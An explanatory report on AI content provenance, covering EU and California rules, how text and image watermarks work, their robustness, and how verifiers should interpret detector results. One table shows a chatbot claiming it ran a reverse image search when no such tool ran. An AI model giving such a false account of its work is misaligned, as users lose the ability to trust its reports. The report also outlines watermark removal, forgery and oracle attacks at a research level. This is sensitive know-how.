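The code could also help verifiers share results. Its signatories must let people check content for free and must state, where feasible, whether a result came from metadata, a watermark or something else. A user can request a signed copy of the result that includes the file's hash and the time of the check. D could pass on this copy for others to verify, instead of summarising the result. According to IPTC, signatories must also provide a common way to send a file to the right detector, or put a public signpost in the file, by 2 February 2027. D would then no longer have to try each company's detector.

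California's AI Transparency Act covers providers whose publicly accessible AI systems have more than one million monthly users. Images, video and audio made by these systems must carry a hidden disclosure that includes the provider's name, the system version and the date, and users must have the option of adding a visible disclosure. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that providers must offer a free tool for detecting their own systems' output. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

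| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking duty for newly released systems | Disclosures and detection tools from large providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty for systems released before August | |
| January 2027 | | Large platforms must detect, keep where feasible, and show provenance data; sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the disclosures |
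| 2 February 2027 | Code signatories' detectors must work together | |
| January 2028 | | New cameras and other recording devices must offer provenance data |

The European code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, so a site can remove A's manifest without breaking any commitment under the code. From January, however, California will require large platforms to keep such records where they can.

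Early compliance was poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a review it conducted with the human rights group WITNESS soon after both laws took effect in August 2026. The reviewers found detectors for six of 13 companies and, according to Indicator, fooled all but one of the detectors. Some companies may still have been using the European extension, but California offered none.

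Young and colleagues argue that current methods can't meet the standard in California's law, which calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible. They also object that the law requires platforms to show provenance data that follows any widely adopted specification. Platforms might therefore display unsigned camera metadata, including false dates, and users might trust it as much as a signed record.

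### How much to show the public

Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because they worry that people will trust weak ones too much. A watermark alone might produce an "AI" label for a real photograph with one trivial edit, whereas a valid manifest can show what the edit was. Under their proposal, forensic investigators, and perhaps journalists, could still see weaker signals because they would combine them with other evidence.

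Young and colleagues cite WITNESS for the opposite worry, that viewers will come to distrust anything without credentials. A bystander filming human rights abuses may have no device that can sign the video. If most professional footage carries credentials and checking tools show nothing for the bystander's video, viewers may distrust it for that reason. Young and colleagues accept that this could happen. They suggest that tools might then also report when they could not establish a file's provenance, and that people would need other evidence to judge the file.

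An explicit message such as "could not establish provenance" might not help, however. Most files would get it for years, and some viewers would read it as an accusation. Whether showing the message does more harm than showing no message depends on how people respond when they see files with and without credentials side by side, and Young and colleagues call for research on this.

Hiding every weak result also withholds useful information. In the flood example, D's worried user would get no result, although A's watermark might have identified the source. A result such as "A's watermark is present, but the picture differs from the file A signed" would be accurate and useful. It would need careful wording, and a chatbot that shortened it to "AI-generated" would recreate the misleading label that Young and colleagues want to avoid.

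The European code requires its signatories, including Microsoft, to give the public a detector for each kind of mark they use if the public may encounter their AI-made pictures. This settles part of the dispute for those companies, because people will be able to check a watermark even when no valid manifest supports it.

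## How watermarks work and how well they survive

A watermark helps a verifier only if it is still readable when the file arrives and nobody else can put the same mark on a real photograph. Both conditions depend on how the mark works. A sentence can hold much less hidden information than a picture, so developers watermark text and images differently.

### Counting favoured words

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple text watermark in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest, then makes the favoured words slightly more likely. The division keeps changing, so readers don't notice the watermark. Anyone with the key can recreate the divisions for a finished text and count its favoured words, without the model or the prompt.

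Text by a person, or by a model that doesn't use this key, also contains favoured words by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (g − cT) / √(Tc(1 − c))

Here T is the number of words tested, g is the number of favoured words among them, and c is the share of favoured words expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words over chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

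Suppose developer B's model wrote a 200-word article about the invented flood, and the watermark favoured half the vocabulary at each word. Chance would produce about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the article has 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. If another company's model then rewrites the article and 112 favoured words remain, z drops to about 1.7. Roughly one unmarked text in 20 would reach that score by chance, so a sensible detector would not report a watermark.

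A small surplus of favoured words can still show up in a longer text. If 56% of the words are favoured, as in the rewritten article, z reaches 4 after about 1,100 words. Adding human-written text makes the watermark harder to detect. If someone pastes B's original 200 words into an article with 800 human-written ones, the expected count of favoured words is 530 out of 1,000, and z is only 1.9.

Light editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed, because whether a word counts as favoured depends on the word before it. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only 56% of the words are unchanged and still follow an unchanged word. The surplus in B's article would fall from 30 to about 17, and z would fall to 2.4. Some schemes use several preceding words, which makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out but easier to break. With four preceding words,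 the same edit would leave only 24% of the positions intact and reduce z to about 1.

OpenAI's own measurements show similar weaknesses in a real product. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes textGrain, the watermark that OpenAI began introducing in October 2026. When OpenAI set the detector to flag about 1% of unmarked text, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. A 1% false-positive rate is also high for checking the web, where it would mean wrongly flagging about ten of every 1,000 human-written pages. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

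### A tournament between words

Sumanth Dathathri, Abigail See and colleagues published the text version of Google DeepMind's SynthID in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses each word by a tournament, which Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining SynthID*. The model draws several candidates for the next word using its normal probabilities, so the same word can enter more than once. The key and the preceding words determine each candidate's score, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners compete again with new scores until one word is left. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether they are higher than chance would produce.

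Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. Half the time, both candidates are the same word, and the winner has a 50% chance of scoring 1. When they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so its chance is 75%. The overall chance is 62.5%, compared with 50% for unmarked text. Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" and "grey" still come up equally often.

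The watermark is much weaker when only one word is correct. In Anthropic's other example, the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a probability of 99%, both candidates will almost always be the same, and the winner scores 1 only 50.5% of the time. This is awkward for fact-checking, because a verifier most needs to check names, dates and figures, and passages full of them carry the weakest mark.

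The favoured-word method raises the model's probabilities for some words. The version of SynthID that Anthropic uses changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between plausible words. Google tested whether users noticed the mark by comparing nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without it. Rijo reports no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

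Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, wherever people use them, and is adding the mark to older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic and Google share a watermarking method, but neither can read the other's marks because each has its own key. A verifier that finds no Claude watermark in the flood article therefore learns nothing about whether B's model wrote it.

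A positive result also doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. Anthropic says its detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Because Claude chooses every word of a translation, a human journalist's accurate report will carry the watermark once Claude has translated it. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in a person's false report, it may change too little for the watermark to be detectable.

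### Hiding a signal in a picture

SynthID for images uses two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished picture and makes tiny changes to it, and a detector (the researchers call it a decoder) looks for those changes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trains such a pair. Leaving out the hidden message, training aims to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

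Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the detector (a different g from the one in the text test), and τ is a random edit such as a crop or a brightness change. The detector should output +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output. The first term penalises missing the mark after an edit, and the second penalises finding a mark that isn't there. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture below ε.

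Raising the limit would make the mark sturdier but easier to see. A longer hidden message also makes it harder to keep the mark both sturdy and invisible. SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture, which can identify the company or product that made it. A number like this can also be used to look up a stored manifest, as the previous section described. Google's detector checks for the mark separately from reading the message, so it can recognise a damaged picture as marked even when the message is unreadable.

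Someone has to decide how high a detector's score must be to indicate a watermark. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing a picture's score with those of pictures known to be marked or unmarked. Suppose Google has 9,999 unmarked pictures and only four of them score at least as high as the picture being tested. The p-value, roughly the chance that an unmarked picture would score so high, is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. The same comparison with marked pictures shows whether the score is unusually low for a marked one. If neither comparison is decisive, the system can leave the picture unclassified.

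The encoder works on finished pictures, so a company can use one encoder for all its image models. But once marked pictures are in circulation, nobody can improve their marks. Google can update the detector to deal with a new attack, though the detector must still recognise old marks despite any weaknesses they have.

### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and several published watermarks on 10,000 photographs with 30 everyday edits. They set each detector so that it would wrongly flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the most severe versions of those edits. The table shows how many marked pictures three of the detectors found.

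| Edit | SynthID-O (Google) | WAM (Meta) | InvisMark (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% | 70% |
| All types, full strength | 99.7% | 83.4% | 60% |
| Loss of quality, such as compression, full strength | 99.99% | 99.4% | 76% |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping and rotation, full strength | 99.97% | 76.0% | 50% |
| Several edits combined, full strength | 98.1% | 56.0% | 7% |

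A screenshot usually resizes and recompresses a picture and may crop it, so the last row is probably the closest match. Based on these figures, a SynthID mark in the flood picture would very likely survive the screenshot that removed its manifest. Another developer's mark might not survive, as the journalists' cropping test of Meta's detector showed.

Google tested its own system here, and had trained it to withstand edits of this kind. Its engineers also set "full strength" at the point where people would judge a picture badly damaged or changed in meaning. The comparison therefore probably favors SynthID, although that bias does not easily explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points on combined edits. The figures are for the partner variant, which may differ from the version in Google's own products.

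A false-positive rate of 0.1% can still mean many errors. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites Google's figure of a million verification requests a day. If half of those files were unmarked and the public detector had the same 0.1% rate, it would wrongly report a watermark 500 times a day. The real number could be much lower. The portal's FAQ says false detections happen "in very rare cases" but gives no rate.

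### An attacker who wants the mark gone

Everyday edits damage a watermark by accident, while someone trying to remove it can keep working until it is gone. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason to think that a capable attacker will usually succeed. Young and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks.

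The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether a changed output is still as good a response to the request as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead from any good output to almost any other. Under these assumptions, the attacker can remove any watermark with little loss of quality, without knowing the key or which method the developer used.

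The attack works because a detector must avoid false alarms. The acceptable pictures of a flooded market street include real photographs and the output of other generators, so a reliable detector can treat only a small fraction of them as marked, say one in 1,000. Developer A's picture starts inside that fraction, but enough random changes that preserve quality turn it into something close to a random pick from all the acceptable pictures. That pick will be unmarked 999 times in 1,000.

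The assumption about quality is fairly safe, since judging a picture is usually easier than making one, and an attacker can just look at it. The assumption about random changes is more doubtful. Good outputs might form separate clusters that small changes can't connect, or the attack might take too many steps to be practical. The attacker may also need a particular picture. For example, someone whose story depends on a specific street and shop sign can't use a picture of just any flooded street. The more details the attacker has to keep, the fewer acceptable pictures there are to move between.

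Other proofs reach the opposite conclusion by assuming a weaker attacker, who is worse than the watermarked model at telling good text from bad and so can't remove the watermark without ruining the text. This assumption is less convincing now that anyone can download a capable model.

The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to remove a mark in practice, so that has to be tested. *MarkNull* (2026) tested attacks on SynthID using 20 pictures made with Google's Imagen 3. The mark survived the weakest attack every time but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise rate, and the researchers had to rely on the Gemini app to detect the mark. Even so, the result is the best available reason not to treat the 99.7% in Google's test as a measure of security.

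Gowal and colleagues at Google call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks by outsiders, who can't see inside the system, too expensive to carry out at scale. That would be valuable against someone producing thousands of fakes a day. It is less reassuring for a verifier checking one picture on the eve of an election, because someone who needs only one fake without a detectable watermark can spend a lot on it. That person could also use a generator that adds no watermark.

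### When a real photograph carries the mark

Removing a watermark deprives a verifier of evidence, while forging one creates false evidence. A forgery can be especially misleading because verifiers have more reason to trust a detected watermark than almost any other sign of AI generation.

Researchers have studied forgery less than removal, but the recent results are worrying. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025) showed that an attacker can copy a watermark from a single marked picture without knowing how the watermarking model works. Anyone can get a marked picture by asking a chatbot for one. The paper studied watermarks added after generation, the same broad type as SynthID.

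*Reject and Report* (2026) examines watermarks that a generator builds into a picture while making it. The paper reports that an existing scheme of this kind accepted up to 46% of one type of forgery in a test on everyday images. The detector labeled the forgeries it rejected as unmarked, just as it labels ordinary photographs. A developer would therefore not know how often people were trying to forge its watermark, or which of its pictures they were using.

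A detector's false-positive rate measures how often it finds a watermark by accident, so it doesn't account for forged watermarks. Suppose a newsroom checks 100 disputed pictures, of which 50 are AI-made and watermarked and 50 are real. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would expect practically every positive result to be correct. But if attackers have forged watermarks on just five of the real pictures, one positive result in 11 is wrong. Even if forgeries are very rare across the web, they are likely to be more common among the pictures people check, because those pictures are often disputed and a dispute gives someone a motive to forge.

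Several defences tie the mark to the picture. *MetaSeal* (2025) notes that a mark is especially easy to transfer when it is the same in every picture, and proposes a cryptographic mark that depends on the content. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID's encoder so that a mark copied from one picture is unlikely to work on another. They also suggest storing fingerprints of generated pictures and accepting a mark only if the picture matches one of them. A real photograph with a forged mark would fail that test unless it closely resembled something the generator had made. This requires a very large database, and accidental matches become more common as it grows.

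*Reject and Report* proposes a watermark that leaves evidence when someone forges it. A verifier could then report an attempted forgery instead of only "no watermark". If someone forged the mark to discredit a photograph, that report would be a reason to examine the photograph more carefully.

These defences don't help when the mark is genuine but its implication is false. An AI tool may properly mark a real photograph after a trivial edit, so a watermark can enable the same reversal attack as a signed record. Google's portal words a positive result as "likely edited or generated" by AI, which covers this case, but it matters whether the user can see which part changed. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, recalls Google saying that the detector highlights the marked parts of an image or video. According to Rijo, Google promises this in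 the portal's FAQ only for segments of video and audio, and for images promises only to state whether a mark exists. If the FAQ is right, a photograph with one retouched corner will get the same answer as an entirely synthetic scene.

### Whose marks a verifier can read

Watermarking spread quickly during 2026. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May and to supported audio at the end of July. On 7 October Google gave everyone access to its detector portal, which checks images, video and audio. Google's July post *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as a SynthID partner, but the portal did not list ElevenLabs in October.

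| Developer | What it marks | Who can check the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video, audio and text | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | Images and audio (SynthID); text in the EU, and elsewhere if API customers choose it (textGrain) | Anyone, for images and audio; approved researchers and organisations, for text |
| NVIDIA, Kakao | Media with SynthID | Anyone, through Google's portal |
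| Apple | SynthID partner | Google's portal, "soon" |
| Anthropic | Text (a version of SynthID) | Detection service announced in August |

Two companies that use the same watermarking technology may not detect each other's marks in all their tools. According to Simons, when the portal opened, the Gemini app could detect only Google's SynthID marks, and OpenAI's website could detect only OpenAI's. Someone who asked Gemini to check a ChatGPT picture for a watermark could therefore have got a negative answer, even though Google invented the watermark.

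gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reports the total as of October. Google had put it at more than 100 billion in May. If the two figures count the same things, the companies using SynthID were marking more than half a billion items a day over the summer. But nobody has published a comparable total for unmarked AI media, so these figures don't show what share of synthetic pictures carries a mark.

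The portal's list leaves out much of the industry, including xAI, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Meta. Meta has its own detector, and other missing companies may also use marks that Google's portal can't read. Judging pictures by their appearance doesn't reliably fill this gap.

Open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem than companies that haven't joined. Whoever runs the model can turn off the marking software, so even a willing developer can't guarantee that every picture carries a mark. Publishing the encoder or detector along with the model makes attacks easier. Gowal and colleagues expect marks to be particularly easy to remove in that case and consider false positives the more important risk. They also warn that an open version of a watermark could help attackers practise against a company's private version if the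 two are similar.

Watermarks therefore work best for identifying material made by people who aren't trying to deceive anyone or don't know the mark is there. Detecting such material is still useful, as with the picture of the Filipino lawmaker, which a web developer made for fun.

### A public detector and its other users

A watermark detector that only its owner can use is little help to a verifier at another company. Opening it to the public lets a journalist, a rival's chatbot or a worried relative check a file directly, but it also lets attackers test whether they have removed or forged a mark. Security researchers call this an oracle attack, because the attacker learns from the detector's results. Without those results, someone who has altered a picture cannot tell whether the mark is gone.

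Young and colleagues wrote in January that developers need additional safeguards, such as multiple watermarks and unique keys, before they make watermark detectors public. A developer could put two marks in each picture and release a detector for only one. Anyone who used the public detector to confirm that a picture was clean would still leave the second mark for investigators to find. If different products or customers had separate keys, an attacker who worked out one key could not use it to forge marks made with the other keys.

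Other safeguards limit what an attacker can learn. Gowal and colleagues suggest restricting how fast anyone can query the detector. Google's portal has daily limits, bans automated bulk checking and requires users to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. It reports only whether it found a mark and, for video and audio, where. An attacker learns less from a yes or no than from a score, which would also show whether an alteration had partly worked.

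These limits make an attack harder but don't prevent it. An attacker can open several accounts, and someone with only one picture to clean may not need many attempts. The limits also affect legitimate users, and Simons objects that people without an account at one of the three companies can't check a file at all. The ban on bulk checking is a bigger obstacle for automated verifiers, because a chatbot that sent every uploaded picture to the portal would break the portal's terms. OpenAI has offered developers an automated service for checking images and audio since July, but it covers only OpenAI's own output.

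OpenAI has been more cautious with text. Researchers and expert organisations must apply for access to its detector, and Rijo reports that the company said it kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. That decision is reasonable, given a detection rate of 17% after moderate editing.

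## Which authenticity claims a verifier should avoid

A user wants to know whether a picture is real, but a verifier's tools give narrower results, such as "watermark not detected" or "signature valid". The verifier has to explain these results in a sentence that someone may act on, and can easily turn a result that should shift the user's opinion only slightly into a flat yes or no. Probability theory shows how large the shift should be.

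### What a blank result is worth

A blank result comes from a check that finds no manifest and no watermark. Its value is easiest to work out with odds, which divide the chance that a file is synthetic by the chance that it is real. A 50% chance of "synthetic" is odds of 1, and a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. A test result changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × (share of synthetic files that give this result / share of real files that give it)

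As an invented example, suppose half the files are synthetic, 42% of the synthetic files still carry a mark the verifier can read, and real files never set off the detector. Synthetic files then give a blank result 58% of the time, and real files always do. A blank result therefore lowers the chance that a file is synthetic from 50% to 37%. If the synthetic files come from people trying to deceive, and only 5% still carry a readable mark, a blank result lowers the chance only to 49%.

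If a file has an even chance of being synthetic, finding no mark lowers that chance to 5% only if about 95% of synthetic files have readable marks. Nobody has published the actual percentage, but it is unlikely to be that high because so many generators are outside the marking schemes.

Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none. If the detector flags the same 42% of synthetic files and wrongly flags one real file in 1,000, a positive result is 420 times as likely for a synthetic file as for a real one. It would raise the probability that a file is synthetic from 50% to 99.8%. Forged marks on real files would lower that figure.

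OpenAI has published rates that allow a similar calculation for text. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked passages, it detected the watermark in 42.2% of Romanian test passages and 69.0% of Spanish ones, the lowest and highest rates among the EU's 24 official languages. At these rates, if half of a set of texts are watermarked ChatGPT output and the rest have no watermark, a Romanian text in which the detector finds no watermark still has a 37% chance of having come from ChatGPT, and a Spanish one has a 24% chance. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark where detection is weak.

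A verifier often has access to only one company's detector. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all files are synthetic, that the company's tools made a fifth of those, and that 90% of its marks are still readable. If the detector finds no mark in a file, the chance that the company's tools made it falls from 10% to about 1%, but the chance that any AI tool made it falls only from 50% to 45%.

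### Reading a classifier's score

AI-content classifiers don't need a mark, so they can test any file, but they also flag some real ones. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of synthetic files and passes 95% of real ones, and it is run on 10,000 files, of which 500 (5%) are synthetic. It flags 475 of the synthetic files and 475 of the 9,500 real ones, so half of its alarms are false. If half of the files had been synthetic, 95% of the alarms would have been correct. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a verifier therefore needs to know roughly how common synthetic files are among those tested, as well as how accurate the classifier is.

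An accuracy of 95% is realistic only in good conditions. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors reach about that level on known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. Pictures in which AI has filled in or extended one area are harder to detect. Young and colleagues also cite research in which attacks pushed the detection rate for deepfakes below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. If the classifier in the example caught only 30% of the fakes, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. A file that passed would still have a 3.7% chance of being synthetic, only slightly less than the 5% chance before the check.

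Training a detector on images altered to fool detectors can help it resist attacks, though a new attack could still succeed. In Microsoft's experiments, this training cut the success rate of attackers who had no access to the detector's internals from 41% to 2%.

Many classifiers return a score, but a score of 0.97 can be read as a 97% chance that AI made the picture only if someone has confirmed that about 97% of files with that score are synthetic. Even then, this holds only for a similar mix of real and synthetic files. If a score was reliable on a test set that was half fakes, it will be too high for an insurer whose customers mostly submit real pictures.

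Young and colleagues recommend that detection services withhold their scores even from trusted partners, to make attacks harder. But an honest verifier that receives only the label "fake" can't tell a borderline case from a clear one, so it should at least report the detector's measured error rates along with the label.

### Seven claims and what to say instead

The table lists seven claims that go further than the evidence. The last column gives a sentence that a verifier could defend.

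| Claim | Inference that fails | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "This picture is authentic", after a blank result | Synthetic files have marks, so a file without one is real. | "I found no signed record or watermark. Many real pictures and many AI-generated ones have neither." |
| "This is not AI", after one company's detector finds nothing | If one company's mark is missing, no company's model made the picture. | "Google's detector found no SynthID watermark. A generator that doesn't use SynthID could have made the picture." |
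| "This is true", after a valid manifest | A signature on the file also vouches for the event. | "Company A signed this file, and it has not changed since. The signature doesn't show that the caption is correct." |
| "This is fake", after a watermark on a lightly edited photograph | An AI tool handled the file, so it invented the scene. | "An AI tool processed this file. The watermark doesn't show how much the tool changed." |
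| "Several sources confirm this", when nobody has traced them | Three pages are three independent witnesses. | "Three pages describe the flood. None names a witness, and all three may go back to one post." |
| "No news site has this picture, so AI generated it" | A search would have found a real picture. | "I found no earlier copy. That is normal for a new photograph and for a new fake." |
| "I ran a reverse image search", when no such tool ran | A model's description of its work is a record of that work. | "I searched the web for a description of the picture. I did not search for the image itself." |

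Failing to find an earlier copy of a picture is often weak evidence that it is synthetic. Suppose searches find earlier copies of 30% of the real pictures people ask about and 10% of the synthetic ones. If a picture was equally likely to be real or synthetic before the search, finding nothing raises the probability that it is synthetic only to 56%. GPT-5 relied on a failed search when it called a Reuters photograph AI-generated. A failed search is stronger evidence when the archive should contain the picture. If a caption credits an agency whose complete archive lacks the photograph, the credit is probably false.

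The claim about a reverse image search is the easiest to prevent, because the software that runs the model logs its tool calls. A developer can attach that log to the answer so that users don't have to rely on the model's account.

Calling a picture fake because an AI tool processed it can be particularly harmful because it makes a reversal attack work. Young and colleagues describe a version that doesn't alter the original. The attacker gives a real photograph to an image generator, asks for a similar picture, and runs a detector on the new one. The detector correctly identifies the new picture as synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as proof that the original is fake. A verifier should therefore state exactly which file it tested.

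An invalid manifest can be similarly misleading, because "invalid" sounds like a finding of tampering. According to Google's Gemini help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a manifest can also be marked invalid because it uses an older version of the format, comes from a product that isn't on C2PA's conforming list, or contains an error from a software bug. A verifier can therefore say that the record is unreliable, but the result doesn't justify accusing whoever posted the file.

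### How OpenAI and Google word their results

OpenAI's verification page accepts an image, an audio file or a PDF and reports whether it finds C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark or no supported signal. When OpenAI announced the tool in May 2026, it promised not to draw a definitive conclusion when no signal is found.

This caution is warranted even for pictures made with OpenAI's own models. On its help page, the company promises that API output carries provenance signals, but it excludes some older models. One of them is GPT-Image-1.5, which made some of the synthetic pictures in the study of receipts and damage photographs. OpenAI's tool could therefore find no signal in one of those pictures even when working as intended.

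OpenAI has also become more careful about positive results. In May it presented the tool as a way to check whether an image "was generated" with its products. On the current page it refers to content "processed by OpenAI tools", which also covers a real photograph retouched with them. It explains on the help page that a signal doesn't show how much of the content the tools generated or edited.

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide to its automated checking service, gives the most specific advice, which is for developers who build verifiers. It tells them to treat a positive result as evidence of one signal, not as a file's complete history, and a negative result as an absence of detected evidence. It also tells them to add human review to automated decisions when the stakes are high. The service returns a separate entry for each check, not an overall verdict, and omits checks that don't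 apply to the file, so a verifier can tell "found nothing" from "did not check".

The service's C2PA check returns "detected" only if the manifest lists OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content. A picture with a valid manifest from another AI company therefore gets "not_detected", although other fields in the same reply can identify that company. A program that reads only the main result could miss a signed statement that AI made the picture.

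Newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply to OpenAI for higher usage limits. Commercial fraud prevention doesn't currently qualify, so an insurer would have to check damage photographs within the default limits.

Google's two services describe a missing watermark differently. According to Rijo, the portal's FAQ says a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI and recommends collecting more than one piece of evidence before deciding. The portal's front page warns, "This is not a general AI detector." The Gemini help page is less careful. It says that if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark, the picture "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", although another company's AI could have made it.

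On the same help page, Google acknowledges that repeated alterations can make a watermark undetectable and that small edits may not carry one. Its claim is therefore too strong even for pictures made with its own tools. In the example with one company's detector, a blank result lowered the chance that the company's tools had made the picture from 10% to about 1%. If deceivers had left only 5% of the watermarks readable, it would have lowered the chance only to about 9.5%. Google also suggests asking Gemini "Is this a real video?", which a watermark check can't answer.

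Chatbots' ordinary answers contain fewer cautions than these pages. In NewsGuard's test, the three chatbots disclosed in only 2.5% to 13% of cases that they couldn't detect AI content.

Users are poorly equipped to correct a verifier that claims too much. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the participants did slightly worse than chance. They were too quick to accept synthetic images and audio and to dismiss genuine video and text. Legal training gave no advantage, and people were most confident about the type of media they judged least accurately.

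With only 28 items, a few unusually convincing fakes or odd-looking real videos could have pulled the average below chance. Untrained people did better in the receipt study, but they would still have left many of a verifier's mistakes uncorrected.

### When caution stops helping

A warning such as "I can't be certain whether this is real" carries information only if the verifier leaves it out when the evidence is strong. If a developer responded to these problems by having the verifier add the warning to every answer, it would always be accurate, but it would be just as likely to appear with a real picture as with a fake. The fraction in the odds formula would then equal 1, and the odds would not change.

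Constant doubt also helps people who want to dismiss real footage. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can more plausibly claim that the recording is fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. If a verifier had answered every question about the photograph of the graves in Minab with "this cannot be verified", the accounts that called it AI-generated could have quoted that answer as support. Young and colleagues already see people increasingly using results from AI detection tools to dismiss authentic content.

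A verifier can often make a firm statement if it keeps the statement narrow. Grok said a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza was from Iraq, but the Associated Press's records gave the place and date. A chatbot that found those records could have named the agency, place and date without hedging, and without deciding whether a picture can ever be proved real.

Whether to give a verdict at all depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct verdict is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs 4 points, and no verdict scores 0. If the verdict has a probability p of being right, its expected value is

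p − 4(1 − p)

A verdict has an expected score above zero only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. In the earlier examples, a verifier should therefore withhold a verdict after a blank result, which leaves a 63% chance that the file is real, and after a classifier alarm that is right half the time. It should report a detected watermark, because an AI tool almost certainly processed the file. If a verifier loses 19 points for wrongly calling a real photograph fake, it needs to be more than 95% sure before calling a photograph fake. A verifier that never gave a verdict would always score 0, even in cases with clear evidence.

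Tests can discourage a verifier from abstaining. NewsGuard's rule counted refusals as failures, so guessing could never lower a chatbot's score. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a test would be training it not to abstain. Test designers could instead penalize wrong answers more than refusals and publish the number of each.

Telling a model to abstain when its confidence is low would probably not solve the problem. In the receipt study, the models almost never chose "unsure", and GPT-5.1's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that people's confidence wasn't much use either. A developer would do better to base the threshold for abstaining on the measured error rates of the tools the verifier runs.

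### What "authentic" means in court

Courts use "authentic" in a narrower sense than most chatbot users do. Under Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party says it is. The same file can be authentic for one purpose and not for another. The invented flood picture is not authentic if someone offers it as a photograph of a market street, but it is authentic if they offer it as an image that developer A's model generated, and A's watermark helps to prove that. A verifier could adopt this usage by always saying what the file is authentic as.

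*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case in which a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. The file's technical history was unknown, and the police never recovered the device that made it. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and the Iowa Supreme Court held that her testimony was enough to authenticate the video. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording. A check for manifests and watermarks would probably have found nothing, even though her testimony was strong evidence from outside the file.

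The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of Rule 901(c) that covers disputes over whether an item is an AI fabrication. The party alleging fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the party offering the item would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness's testimony would not ordinarily be enough for this, because a good fake could fool the witness too.

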